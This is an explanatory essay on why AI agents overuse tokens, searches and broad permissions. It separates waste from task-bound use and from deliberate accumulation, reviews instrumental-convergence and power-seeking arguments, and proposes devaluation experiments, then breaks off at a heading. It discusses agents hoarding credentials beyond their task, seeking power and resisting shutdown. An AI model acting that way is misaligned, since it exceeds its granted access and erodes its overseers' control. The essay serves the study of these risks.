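# Wasteful resource use by AI agents, and how to tell it from a drive to accumulate

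## Excess resource use and three explanations for it

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it search the web, open files, run code or send messages in the course of a task. Agents often use more resources than the task needs. They reason at length about simple questions, repeat searches, and work with access to far more data than the job involves. Much of this may be plain inefficiency, but it also resembles the resource gathering that AI safety researchers have long expected of capable goal-directed systems, since resources help with almost any goal. Telling the two apart matters because waste calls for better training and tighter settings, while an agent that stocks up for later raises the problem of keeping it under human control.

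In a hypothetical but ordinary run, an employee asks an agent whether she is free to meet a client on Thursday at three, and whether that day is a holiday in Lisbon, where the client works. The agent generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning. It runs the same web search three times and finds no holiday each time. It reads her calendar through a permission that covers every mailbox, file and calendar in the company's workspace. Then it correctly answers that the meeting can go ahead.

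The agent may have used so many resources because its training never rewarded economy. It may also have overestimated the difficulty of the question, or checked repeatedly because a wrong answer would have serious consequences. An administrator may have granted the wide permission before the agent ran, or the agent may have taken it because it would be useful later. The transcript is compatible with all of these explanations.

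### What an agent uses, and who pays

Reasoning tokens are the words or parts of words that a model generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI hides them from the developers who use its models but bills them as output, and says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The calendar agent's reasoning cost a dollar at the September 2026 rate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Pricing* lists as $50 per million output tokens.

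A tool call is a request by the model to an outside program, such as a search engine or a database. OpenAI charges one cent per web search, plus the price of feeding the results to the model. The total cost can be higher than that. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents in which the surrounding program sent the whole history back to the model at every round, so the user pays for the results of a pointless search again at each later step. Users also pay for tasks that fail.

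A permission scope is the range of data and actions that a credential or tool gives access to. Google offers a calendar scope that shows only when a person is free, which would have been enough for the calendar half of the employee's question. Its broadest calendar scope lets an application see, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that works. An overly broad scope costs no extra money, but it creates risk for the account's owner and for anyone else whose data is accessible with the same credential.

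The agent itself therefore faces almost no penalty for the resources it uses. Reasoning tokens are a partial exception because they take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The agent faces no penalty for using more of them until the window is full. OpenAI then returns an incomplete response, sometimes with no visible answer, and the task fails.

### Training that ignores cost

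Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely. Under outcome-only reward, the score depends only on the final answer, regardless of the resources used to reach it. The score is typically one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

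Suppose one attempt at the Lisbon question uses one search, another uses three, and both get the answer right. They earn the same score. As long as some other attempts fail, the update reinforces the two unnecessary searches along with everything else in the successful attempt. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, trace part of the needless tool use they observe to this way of scoring. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a common safeguard is a hard cap on the number of calls per attempt. A cap limits the total, but extra calls within it still don't lower the score.

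Suppose one more search costs *c* and raises the chance of a correct answer by Δ, and a correct answer is worth *v* to the payer. The search is worth buying only if *v*Δ > *c*, but an agent that maximizes outcome-only reward gains from it whenever Δ > 0. For example, if a one-cent search raises the chance from 98.0% to 98.1% and a correct answer is worth $2, the agent's expected reward rises, but the payer gets only a fifth of a cent of expected value. If Δ is zero, the agent still loses nothing by searching. Overuse can therefore be rational for the agent and wasteful for the payer, even if the agent has no goal beyond the current task.

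### What counts as excess

Excess is resource use above the least that would have sufficed, given what the agent could know when it acted.

The minimum resources a task requires are hard to determine. Bai and colleagues ran each of eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same task differed thirtyfold. The cheapest successful run gives a rough estimate of what the task required, although a lucky guess can also make a run cheap.

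The program around the model, which developers call a harness, sets its own minimum level of resource use. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, hold the model fixed and work out how much the harness must use. When each step in a chain of *n* steps needs only the result of the one before, a harness that passes along just that result sends the model an amount of text proportional to *n*. A harness that resends the full history at each step sends an amount proportional to *n*². At a hundred steps, that is about fifty times as much text, and none of the increase comes from the model's choices.

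The clause about what the agent could know rules out judging by hindsight. The first Lisbon search found no holiday and did not change the answer, but there might have been a holiday, and checking cost a cent. *ToolGate* (2026) borrows the value-of-information rule from decision theory, which says to seek outside evidence only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The first search meets this test, but the second, which used identical words, fails it unless the first had timed out or returned an error.

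Researchers who measure overuse can often judge it only in hindsight. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran models on the same questions with a tool forbidden and with it required, then computed the score of a policy that picks the better result each time. They say that no agent could follow this policy in advance. On one task, describing people and things named in real chat logs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would search on 39% of questions under this policy and score 0.94. When the model chose for itself, it searched on 32% and scored 0.85, the same as with no search. Because the hindsight policy used more searches, the gap reflects badly placed searches and bad luck at least as much as too many searches. A single run in everyday use provides even less evidence because, as *ToolGate* points out, it shows the result of making the call or of skipping it, never both.

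### Three explanations

Waste is excess that adds nothing to the task and that the agent does not keep for later use. The two repeated Lisbon searches look like waste.

Task-bound acquisition means getting or using a resource because it helps the current task, and stopping when the task ends. The search that raised the odds from 98.0% to 98.1% is an example, even though it was a poor use of the payer's money. The workspace-wide permission would also count if the agent needed a calendar that a narrower permission had failed to open.

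Accumulation means getting or keeping resources for their value beyond the present task. An agent that stored the workspace credential for a future job would be accumulating, even if it also needed the credential for the present task.

One run can include wasted reasoning, a useful search and a hoarded credential, so it makes more sense to explain the use of each resource separately than to classify the whole agent. Task-bound acquisition already involves gathering resources as a means to a further goal, so showing that an agent does this is far from enough to show accumulation. The log of a run may look identical under every explanation up to the agent's answer. The explanations differ in how the agent's behavior would change if circumstances changed. An experimenter could test this through outcome devaluation, which means making the result of a search worthless after training and checking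 whether the agent keeps searching.

### Where waste comes from

Waste has several sources, and they call for different repairs.

A habit is an action triggered by a cue that accompanied past reward, regardless of the current value of the action's result. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, deliberately produced something close to a habit. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where it does not, and added a meaningless tag resembling a web-index label to every factual question. They then added the tag to school-level mathematics problems from outside the training set. The agent searched the web at a rate of 40.1% on the tagged problems, against 0.9% on the same problems without the tag. Accuracy was similar (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without), so a reward for correct answers gave the agent little incentive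 to search less. When the researchers subtracted half a point for each call that a second model judged unnecessary, the search rate on tagged problems fell to 0.2%.

The agent may not have searched purely out of habit, though, and may partly have taken the tag as a hint that a search would help. When the researchers instead marked the factual questions with labels that suggested computer code, needless searching rose by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the tag's meaning mattered.

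Excess tool use may come from misjudged need, where the agent underrates what it can do unaided or overrates what the tool will add. Zeng and colleagues found that models call tools almost as often on problems they usually solve alone as on problems they usually fail. They attribute this to the models misjudging their own knowledge. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) complicate this explanation in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, recorded before the models produced any output. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier correctly identified the one that needed it 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Yet one of those models, Llama-3.3-70B, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

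Sun and colleagues conclude that models know when they need a tool but fail to act on that knowledge. This goes somewhat further than their result, because the classifier shows that the information is present inside the model but not whether the model uses it when deciding to call a tool. Still, some tool use that looks like misjudged need may instead come from a general tendency to use whatever tool is available.

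Failure to stop is easier to recognize. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the 100 software problems that every model failed than on the problems every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. They suspect that models lack a reliable way to recognize a hopeless task. Among runs on the same problem, those that used more tokens also repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes a 2025 account by Anthropic of early agents that started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic addressed this mainly by rewriting the prompts. Sometimes the harness is at fault. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) defines an "infinite agentic loop" as a feedback path that keeps triggering resource-intensive actions with no effective limit, so that a model's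 output can keep the loop running and no other part of the program will end it.

Excess use can also come from defaults that a developer or user chose, perhaps without noticing. OpenAI lets developers set how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and several of its models default to medium. CData, which makes software connectors, notes that Google provides read-only calendar scopes but that CData's Google Calendar driver exposes only the full-access one. An agent using that driver therefore has write access even when it only needs to read.

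Users' instructions also affect how much an agent uses. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), reducing a full specification of a coding task to a plain prose description raised token use by 29.7%. Not all of that increase should count as the agent's excess, because an agent with a vaguer description has more to find out. Much of the increase may have been necessary given what the agent knew, and the user could have avoided that part by providing the full specification.

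### How often users meet it

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) best shows how this looks to users. The study, published in October, draws on 163,487 posts about AI agents in eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 4,367 posts in which an agent handled a delegated task in a way its user did not expect. Some posts described more than one failure, so the total was 6,623 failures in 23 categories.

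The largest category, at 15.4%, was unbounded or idle execution, in which an agent keeps running or consuming resources without meaningful progress. One user described an agent that apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Resource inefficiency, in which an agent uses time, computing or money out of proportion to its progress, accounted for 9.1%. One agent made a separate model call for each of 50 items that a simple lookup could have handled. Premature termination, in which an agent stops before the work is complete, made up 4.5%. Mittal and colleagues put these categories in one group totaling 29.0%, but excluding premature termination, which is the opposite of excess, leaves 24.5%.

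These percentages are shares of reported failures, so they do not mean that 15.4% of runs stall or that 15.4% of users complain of stalling. The 1,017 instances in 163,487 posts amount to about six per thousand. Users also judge excess against their own expectations, which may allow for more or less than the minimum the task needed. Mittal and colleagues use the Reddit counts to identify kinds of failure, not to estimate how often they occur.

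To measure frequency, they surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each of them descriptions of five categories. Of the 17 who rated unbounded or idle execution, 11 had experienced it. The sample is small and made up of heavy users of agents, many of them software engineers. It is enough to conclude that many people who delegate a lot of work to agents have seen one keep running to no purpose, but not to estimate how many runs go that way.

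None of the 23 categories describes an agent keeping resources after its task ends. Users could rarely see this happen, so the lack of such a category is only weak evidence against accumulation.

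## What an agent that accumulates resources would do

People expected capable agents to gather resources before language-model agents existed. The expectation comes from an argument about goals in general, which its proponents made about hypothetical systems far more capable than a calendar assistant. The argument also has implications for how such an agent would spend its resources, and the Lisbon run fits these less well than one might expect from the size of its bill.

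### Why most goals favor more resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text from his website, Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting both. Its chess goal gives it no reason not to break into computers or rob banks to get them. It would also rather have resources sooner, because it can use them for longer and can keep others from using them.

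The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them as means. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no urge to file their tax returns, but they file because not filing would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want. An agent could likewise accumulate resources without any urge to, because they help its plans succeed. Such an agent would stop collecting a resource that no longer helped.

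Omohundro and Bostrom also expect the agent to be economical. Omohundro's abstract lists a drive to use resources efficiently alongside the drive to acquire them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains that an AI has finite time, matter, energy and computing power, so it achieves more by using them well. Bostrom expects agents to look for faster algorithms and for ways to build things with cheaper materials and less energy. An agent that acquired computing power and then used it on identical web searches would be undermining its own goals. Waste is therefore evidence against a drive to accumulate, at least when the agent could have used the wasted resource for something else.

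Bostrom also limits the prediction about acquisition. He expects unlimited acquisition from a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can get each additional resource with very little effort. Agents without an easy way to acquire more may find that it isn't worth the effort, and agents with competitors may find that others have already taken the available resources. An office agent only partly fits these conditions, because it has little prospect of buying a data center but may be able to get a broader permission with one request.

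### Power as a range of reachable outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another and a reward attached to each state. Power, in their definition, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they average over many possible reward functions:

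Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward an agent could collect from *s* onward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because an agent already in *s* can no longer affect that reward. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

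Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left takes it to outcome A, where it stays. Going right takes it to a junction, where it can choose B, C or D and stay there. If the agent ranks the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to come first, so going right is best in three quarters of the possible rankings. If each outcome's reward is instead a random number between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

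The proof does not need random rankings. If a reward function makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right the best choice. Every reward function that favors left therefore has a partner that favors right. The reverse does not hold, because if C has the highest reward, right is still best after the swap. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the ways of relabeling a reward function, in which the choice with more options cannot lose.

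Turner and colleagues' theorem is about keeping options open, not consuming heavily. In one of their examples, a robot in a room with a vase tends not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer possibilities. In another, most reward functions make it best for Pac-Man to stay alive. They offer resource accumulation only as a conjecture, for agents that value the distant future almost as much as the present. They also construct an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Their results describe optimal behavior in finite environments, whereas trained agents are rarely optimal.

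Using up resources usually reduces an agent's options. An agent with 10,000 tokens left can do anything that an agent with 5,000 can do, because it can leave the other 5,000 unused. If unspent tokens stay available, an agent that spends them for no benefit leaves itself with less power, in the theorem's sense.

### Stocks and flows

What an accumulating agent would do with a resource depends on whether it can keep it. An agent can hold stocks, such as credits, accounts and lasting access, and use them later, but flows, such as reasoning tokens and tool calls, are used up as it works. For example, a credential that opens a mailbox today will still open it tomorrow, while repeating a search takes another tool call.

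An accumulating agent has reason to take a broad credential when a narrow one would do, keep it after the task ends, and perhaps open an account that outlasts the session. It would use flows when they help with the current task or help it gain a stock, such as that account, and otherwise save them if it could.

The same resource can be a stock or a flow. A monthly token allowance that rolls over is a stock until the agent spends it, while a credential that expires in an hour is nearly a flow. An agent can also convert one into the other by spending tokens on a program or notes that it can reuse. That spending may look wasteful judged by the current task alone, so an investigator has to check what the agent left behind as well as how much it used.

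In the Lisbon run, only the workspace-wide permission could serve a later purpose. It is useful to the agent only if it outlasts the session and the agent can use it again. An agent that starts its next session with no record of the permission gains little from having kept it.

### One budget, two tasks

Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens for two tasks, and its goal is to complete as many of them as possible. It completes the first task with probability 0.95 if it uses 1,000 tokens and 0.96 if it uses 6,000. It completes the second with probability 0.50 if it uses 4,000 tokens and 0.80 if it uses 9,000.

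| Plan | Tokens on first task | Tokens on second task | Left over | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty on the first | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75 |
| Lavish on the first | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0.96 + 0.50 = 1.46 |
| Cheap on both | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45 |

An extra 5,000 tokens adds one percentage point on the first task and thirty on the second. A maximizer, an agent that seeks the best attainable outcome, therefore uses few tokens on the easy first task and would seem restrained to anyone who watched only that task.

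If tokens left over from the first task vanish before the second begins, and there is no penalty for using them, saving them no longer helps. The same maximizer then uses 6,000 tokens on the first task to gain its one percentage point. Outcome-only reward creates this situation in training.

In a middle case, tokens carry over but the second task may never arrive. If it arrives with probability *q*, saving tokens on the first task gains an expected 0.30*q* and loses 0.01, so it is worthwhile whenever *q* is above one in thirty. A maximizer that might use its tokens later should therefore be careful with them even when that use is quite unlikely.

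An agent that saves tokens from one task for a second is budgeting normally if a user assigned both. An agent that saves them for work nobody assigned would be accumulating, and it would look economical in its logs. If unused tokens carry over, heavy spending on an easy task is evidence against accumulation. If unused tokens expire, the same spending is consistent with a maximizer that cares only about the task, but it isn't evidence of accumulation, because the agent keeps nothing.

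### Maximizing, satisficing and cost

A satisficer, an agent that stops at an outcome that is good enough, can still use disproportionate resources, because satisficing limits the outcome it seeks but not the resources it uses to get there. Disproportionate resource use is therefore not enough to show that an agent is maximizing.

If a satisficer accepts any plan with at least a 0.90 chance of success on the easy task above, both the 1,000-token plan and the 6,000-token plan pass. If it considers the 6,000-token plan first, it will take it and look no further. With a threshold of 0.955, only the 6,000-token plan passes. The agent is satisficing in both cases, and in both it can use six times as many tokens as a 0.95 chance of success requires. To make it economical, someone has to include token use in the definition of good enough, for instance by asking for a 0.90 chance of success within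 2,000 tokens.

An agent with a modest goal can still accumulate resources if it maximizes expected utility. Bostrom imagines such an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for the resources, it keeps checking and acquires more resources to check with. A satisficer that needed to be only 99% sure would stop when it reached that level.

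The paperclip agent has no goal beyond its one task, yet it acquires resources without limit because it never treats the task as finished. Task-bound acquisition is supposed to stop when the task ends, so the boundary between it and accumulation depends partly on whether anyone has specified when the work is done. The Lisbon agent's repeated searches look a little like open-ended checking, but an agent trying to maximize its confidence would have done better to consult a different source.

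### From useful to pursued

Everything so far shows at most that resources would be useful to an agent with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that much of the worry about AI rests on a far stronger claim. He distinguishes the claim that certain things would help many agents achieve their goals from the claim that many agents would pursue them. Arguments for catastrophe require the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue these things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

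Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state can seek power without destroying every competitor, since it may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

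Even an agent with a single goal may not pursue resources that would be useful to it, because of what it would have to give up to get them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time more. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way, since that would delay the milk. Gallow also works out which choices an agent would favor if its desires were random. He finds a bias toward leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires and having more choices later, but no bias toward acquiring resources.

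The informal case for the strong claim is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, ones with undesirable goals, and that these agents will seek power on a catastrophic scale. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be harmless, as in an agent that slightly overvalues green tea. The argument therefore requires severe misalignment, and he thinks the usual examples of training gone wrong are too simple to show that this is likely. In one example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a language model would make this mistake if it could explain what was wrong with it. To support his broader point, he reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, but an answer to a hypothetical question is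 weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task.

The key collector gathered far more keys than it had any use for, because getting keys had coincided with reward in training. So even a hoard is not enough to show that an agent is planning ahead.

Thorstad has three complaints about the power theorem:

- What Turner and colleagues prove bears mainly on avoiding shutdown. The step from there to taking resources at everyone else's expense is the conjecture mentioned above, and they do little to support it.
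- Counting options gives odd results. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going in. One could object that its states are all much alike and that a sensible agent would value them alike. But then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents will choose.
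- An agent acts on the rewards it has, whatever it would do if someone relabeled them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. One can swap the two values on paper, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way.

The last complaint seems to me the most serious, since training does not pick goals out of a hat.

 

Training can make a model express more or less power-seeking reasoning. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested successive versions of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, with questions on topics such as evading shutdown and deceiving people. The share of answers that expressed power-seeking reasoning was 38.2% just before reinforcement learning, peaked at 46.1% early in it and fell to 11.8% by the end.

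### The best reply

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and offers a more general account of power. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Under this definition, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

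A stronger result holds when the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. An agent in the stronger position can then improve on the best lottery available in the weaker one by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every expected-utility maximizer that cares at all which outcome occurs will therefore prefer the stronger position, and will accept some loss or risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can expand an agent's possibilities in this way, because they help with whatever it wants.

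This answers much of Thorstad's complaint about relabeling. The stronger result holds for whatever preferences the agent has, so it doesn't depend on what most possible reward functions would favor. Dreamland doesn't undermine it either, because a network of harmless states does not contain the outcomes available outside it, and so this definition does not rank the network above them.

However, the result rarely applies as it stands. Tarsney concedes that most if not all real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and that treating a resource as useful for every end takes a good deal of idealization. He also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

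An example with four outcomes shows why. Suppose an agent can choose one outcome and either rule it out, which leaves a one-third chance of each of the others, or raise its probability to one half, which leaves a one-sixth chance of each of the others. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers to rule the disaster out, because a good result is then certain instead of five-sixths likely. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes prefers to raise its probability, for a one-half chance instead of one third. No single ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices.

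Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* likewise observes that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily, and that the trade-offs become more complicated without it.

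*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues, in reply to Gallow and without counting goals, that an early shutdown sets back any goal that requires the agent to keep operating for some time. This is a sound argument for persistence, but not for acquiring resources. An agent fetching milk has a reason to stay switched on until it delivers the milk, but no reason to collect money along the way.

Thorstad is right that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the strong claim, and Tarsney presents his own results only as a partial defense of one premise. The weaker theory still gives a usable conditional prediction about smaller questions, such as whether an office agent will keep a credential. The agent is more likely to keep it if the agent has goals that extend past the present task, if the credential will still work when those goals come up, and if keeping it has little downside and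 conflicts with nothing else the agent values. Experimenters can vary each of these conditions, and some have begun to measure how often agents acquire resources when the conditions change.

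## Tests that separate habit, task need and accumulation

An agent that keeps a credential because it will be useful later should stop keeping it once it no longer has that use. Animal psychologists developed this kind of test more than forty years ago to find out whether a rat that gets food by pressing a lever presses it because it wants the food.

### Making a reward worthless

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants a food pellet and expects the press to produce one. Or earlier pellets may have strengthened the pressing, so that the sight of the lever now triggers it whether or not the rat expects food. As long as the rat likes the pellets, both explanations predict that it will press.

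Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, told the two apart by making a food unappealing after training. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and also received a second food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. The usual method is to make the rat ill after eating by injecting it with lithium chloride. When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

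The control rats also had an aversion, and a later test found it about as strong, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats could rely only on their earlier training. If pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant.

Stopping is informative because a change in the food's value can affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces that food and uses the food's current value to decide whether to press (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 2018). Psychologists call such an action goal-directed.

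If the rat keeps pressing the lever, the result is harder to interpret. The lever may be triggering a habit, but the rat may also never have learned which food the lever produced, or may not have developed the aversion to it. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that no established test gives positive evidence of a habit. They argue that an experimenter must rule out goal-directed control and also show that the cue controls the action.

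After long training, rats often keep pressing a lever even for food they would refuse if offered it. But repetition alone doesn't determine whether a habit forms. In research that Bouton (2021) reviews in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, rats that could press at any time formed a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, while rats that earned food only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054. Rats trained with the tone did form a habit when every tone brought at least one reward, but not when only half of the tones did. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

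### Habits in people

Psychologists have had much more trouble producing habits in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported an experiment in which people practiced pressing keys for snacks, then ate their fill of one of the snacks. Those who had practiced over three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had practiced for one day cut back. For years this was the only experiment in which longer training had made people less sensitive to devaluation.

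De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get a similar result and failed each time. In one experiment, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode in plain view and checked whether people still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Practicing 33 times with each signal instead of twice made no difference. Another experiment used loud noises, and a third used points in a game. The last two experiments repeated the snack study. In the final one, the three-day group had pressed an average of 11,407 times and the one-day group 2,105 times, yet both groups cut back equally on the snack they were tired of.

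Participants made some responses for worthless outcomes in all five experiments, so they may have had habits that the experimenters couldn't strengthen by adding practice. De Wit and colleagues also note that the test measures the balance between habit and goal-directed control, so the same continued responding can come from a strong habit or weak goal-directed control.

Later attempts to repeat the snack study also found no effect of extra training, but in two of them most participants kept pressing after only one day of training. The researchers concluded that one day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, either because they could eat it later or because they believed that collecting more counted as doing well. In an earlier study, smokers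 who had just smoked their fill kept working for cigarettes because they knew they would want them again.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money. Participants learned to earn diamonds and gold, and were then told that gold would now reduce their payment. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly cut back on gold, and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. People who rated gold as less unpleasant after the announcement changed their behavior less. Three days of training again produced no more habitual responding than one day did.

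People may still form habits through practice. Bouton suggests that de Wit's participants may have formed habits, but that some feature of the procedure then switched their behavior back to goal-directed control. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite an experiment in which long practice produced more habitual errors than short practice, but only when people had little time to prepare a response. Practice probably builds habits that people can override if they have a moment to think. A model that reasons before each action may also be able to override its habits, so they could be easier to find with its reasoning effort turned down.

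The smokers are the most relevant case for the study of agents. Their behavior looked like a habit, but they were stocking up, because the experimenters had made cigarettes unattractive only temporarily.

### Predictions for agents

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, sketch a devaluation experiment for AI agents but have not run it. The experimenter trains two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, by rewarding them for responding to certain cues. The experimenter then makes the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the copies that it no longer has value, and tests both without feedback.

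That design can separate habit from goal-directed action, but it can't separate task-bound acquisition from accumulation, because both are goal-directed. To separate those two, the experimenter has to make a resource useless for the present task but still useful for something later. The predictions in the table are derived from the definitions of the three behaviors and are not a summary of published results.

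| Change | Habit | Task-bound acquisition | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource useless now, useful later | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Resource useless for everything | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Familiar cue removed, usefulness unchanged | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Price raised | Barely changes | Falls once the price exceeds the benefit to the task | Falls once the price exceeds the present and later benefits together |
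| More tasks announced | No change | No change | Grows |
| Agent told how much is enough | No change | Any overestimate disappears | Continues past that amount |

"Habit" is used here in psychologists' narrow sense, so a tendency that recurs across an agent's tasks is not necessarily a habit. *AgentHabit* (2026) profiles such recurring tendencies, including how thoroughly an agent checks its work, but an agent may check its work every time because checking helps.

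In the Lisbon run, an experimenter could make the workspace-wide credential useless now but useful later by putting the employee's free hours in the prompt, so that the agent has no need to open her calendar, and mentioning that the credential will work for another month. The experimenter could make it useless for everything by saying instead that it expires as soon as the agent answers. If the agent requests the credential in both cases, habit is the likely explanation. If the agent requests it only when the credential will last, the agent is accumulating. If the agent requests it in neither case, the agent was probably interested only in the task. If the agent requests it only when the credential is useless for everything, none of the three explanations fits, which suggests that the agent misunderstood something.

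Real agents will rarely give such clean results, and each may act for several reasons, so the experimenter needs to measure rates over many runs. Suppose an agent requests the credential in 90% of ordinary runs, 60% of runs where it is useful only later, and 30% of runs where it is never useful. Roughly 30 percentage points then depend on the present task, 30 on later use, and 30 on neither. This subtraction assumes that the causes don't interact, but it is more informative than giving the agent a single label.

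### When the predictions fail

The predictions apply only to resources the agent chose to get. If an administrator granted the wide permission, the agent will still have it after every change in the table, which could be mistaken for a habit. The predictions also assume that the agent has a reason to limit its resource use. An agent trained on outcome-only reward has no such reason, so its searching may barely change even if it searches for a purpose. A fairer test would count searches against a budget that the agent needs for the rest of the task.

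Removing a cue can mislead in the opposite direction, because behaviour that continues without the cue may still have been a habit in the original setting. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn in the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but the habit did not predict what they ate in a meeting room. Stale popcorn isn't worth eating, so nothing replaced the habit. If the result is still worth having, goal-directed action may replace it. Bouton's rats switched from habit to goal-directed action when he moved them to an unfamiliar box, and a goal-directed rat still has a reason to keep pressing for food it likes. An agent might likewise search out of habit on a familiar form, and search on an unfamiliar one because it has worked out that searching helps.

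A test can avoid this problem by adding the cue to tasks where the action has no use. Yang and colleagues did this by attaching a meaningless tag to school mathematics problems, and the tag triggered many needless searches.

An agent that takes more resources after hearing about more tasks may just be budgeting for them, if the user has assigned those tasks. Telling an agent how much is enough can also mislead the tester, because the agent may take the information as an order. An accumulating agent that obeys orders would then stop at the stated amount, just like an agent that had overestimated its need. The tester can reduce this risk by presenting the amount as a fact about the task ("one search usually settles this") and leaving the agent free to exceed it.

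An agent might also continue after devaluation because it can't tell that the result is now worthless. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend checking whether the devaluation worked for each participant, not just for the group. This is easy with agents because the experimenter can ask an identical copy what the search would add, which leaves the tested copy undisturbed.

### Ability and goal-directedness

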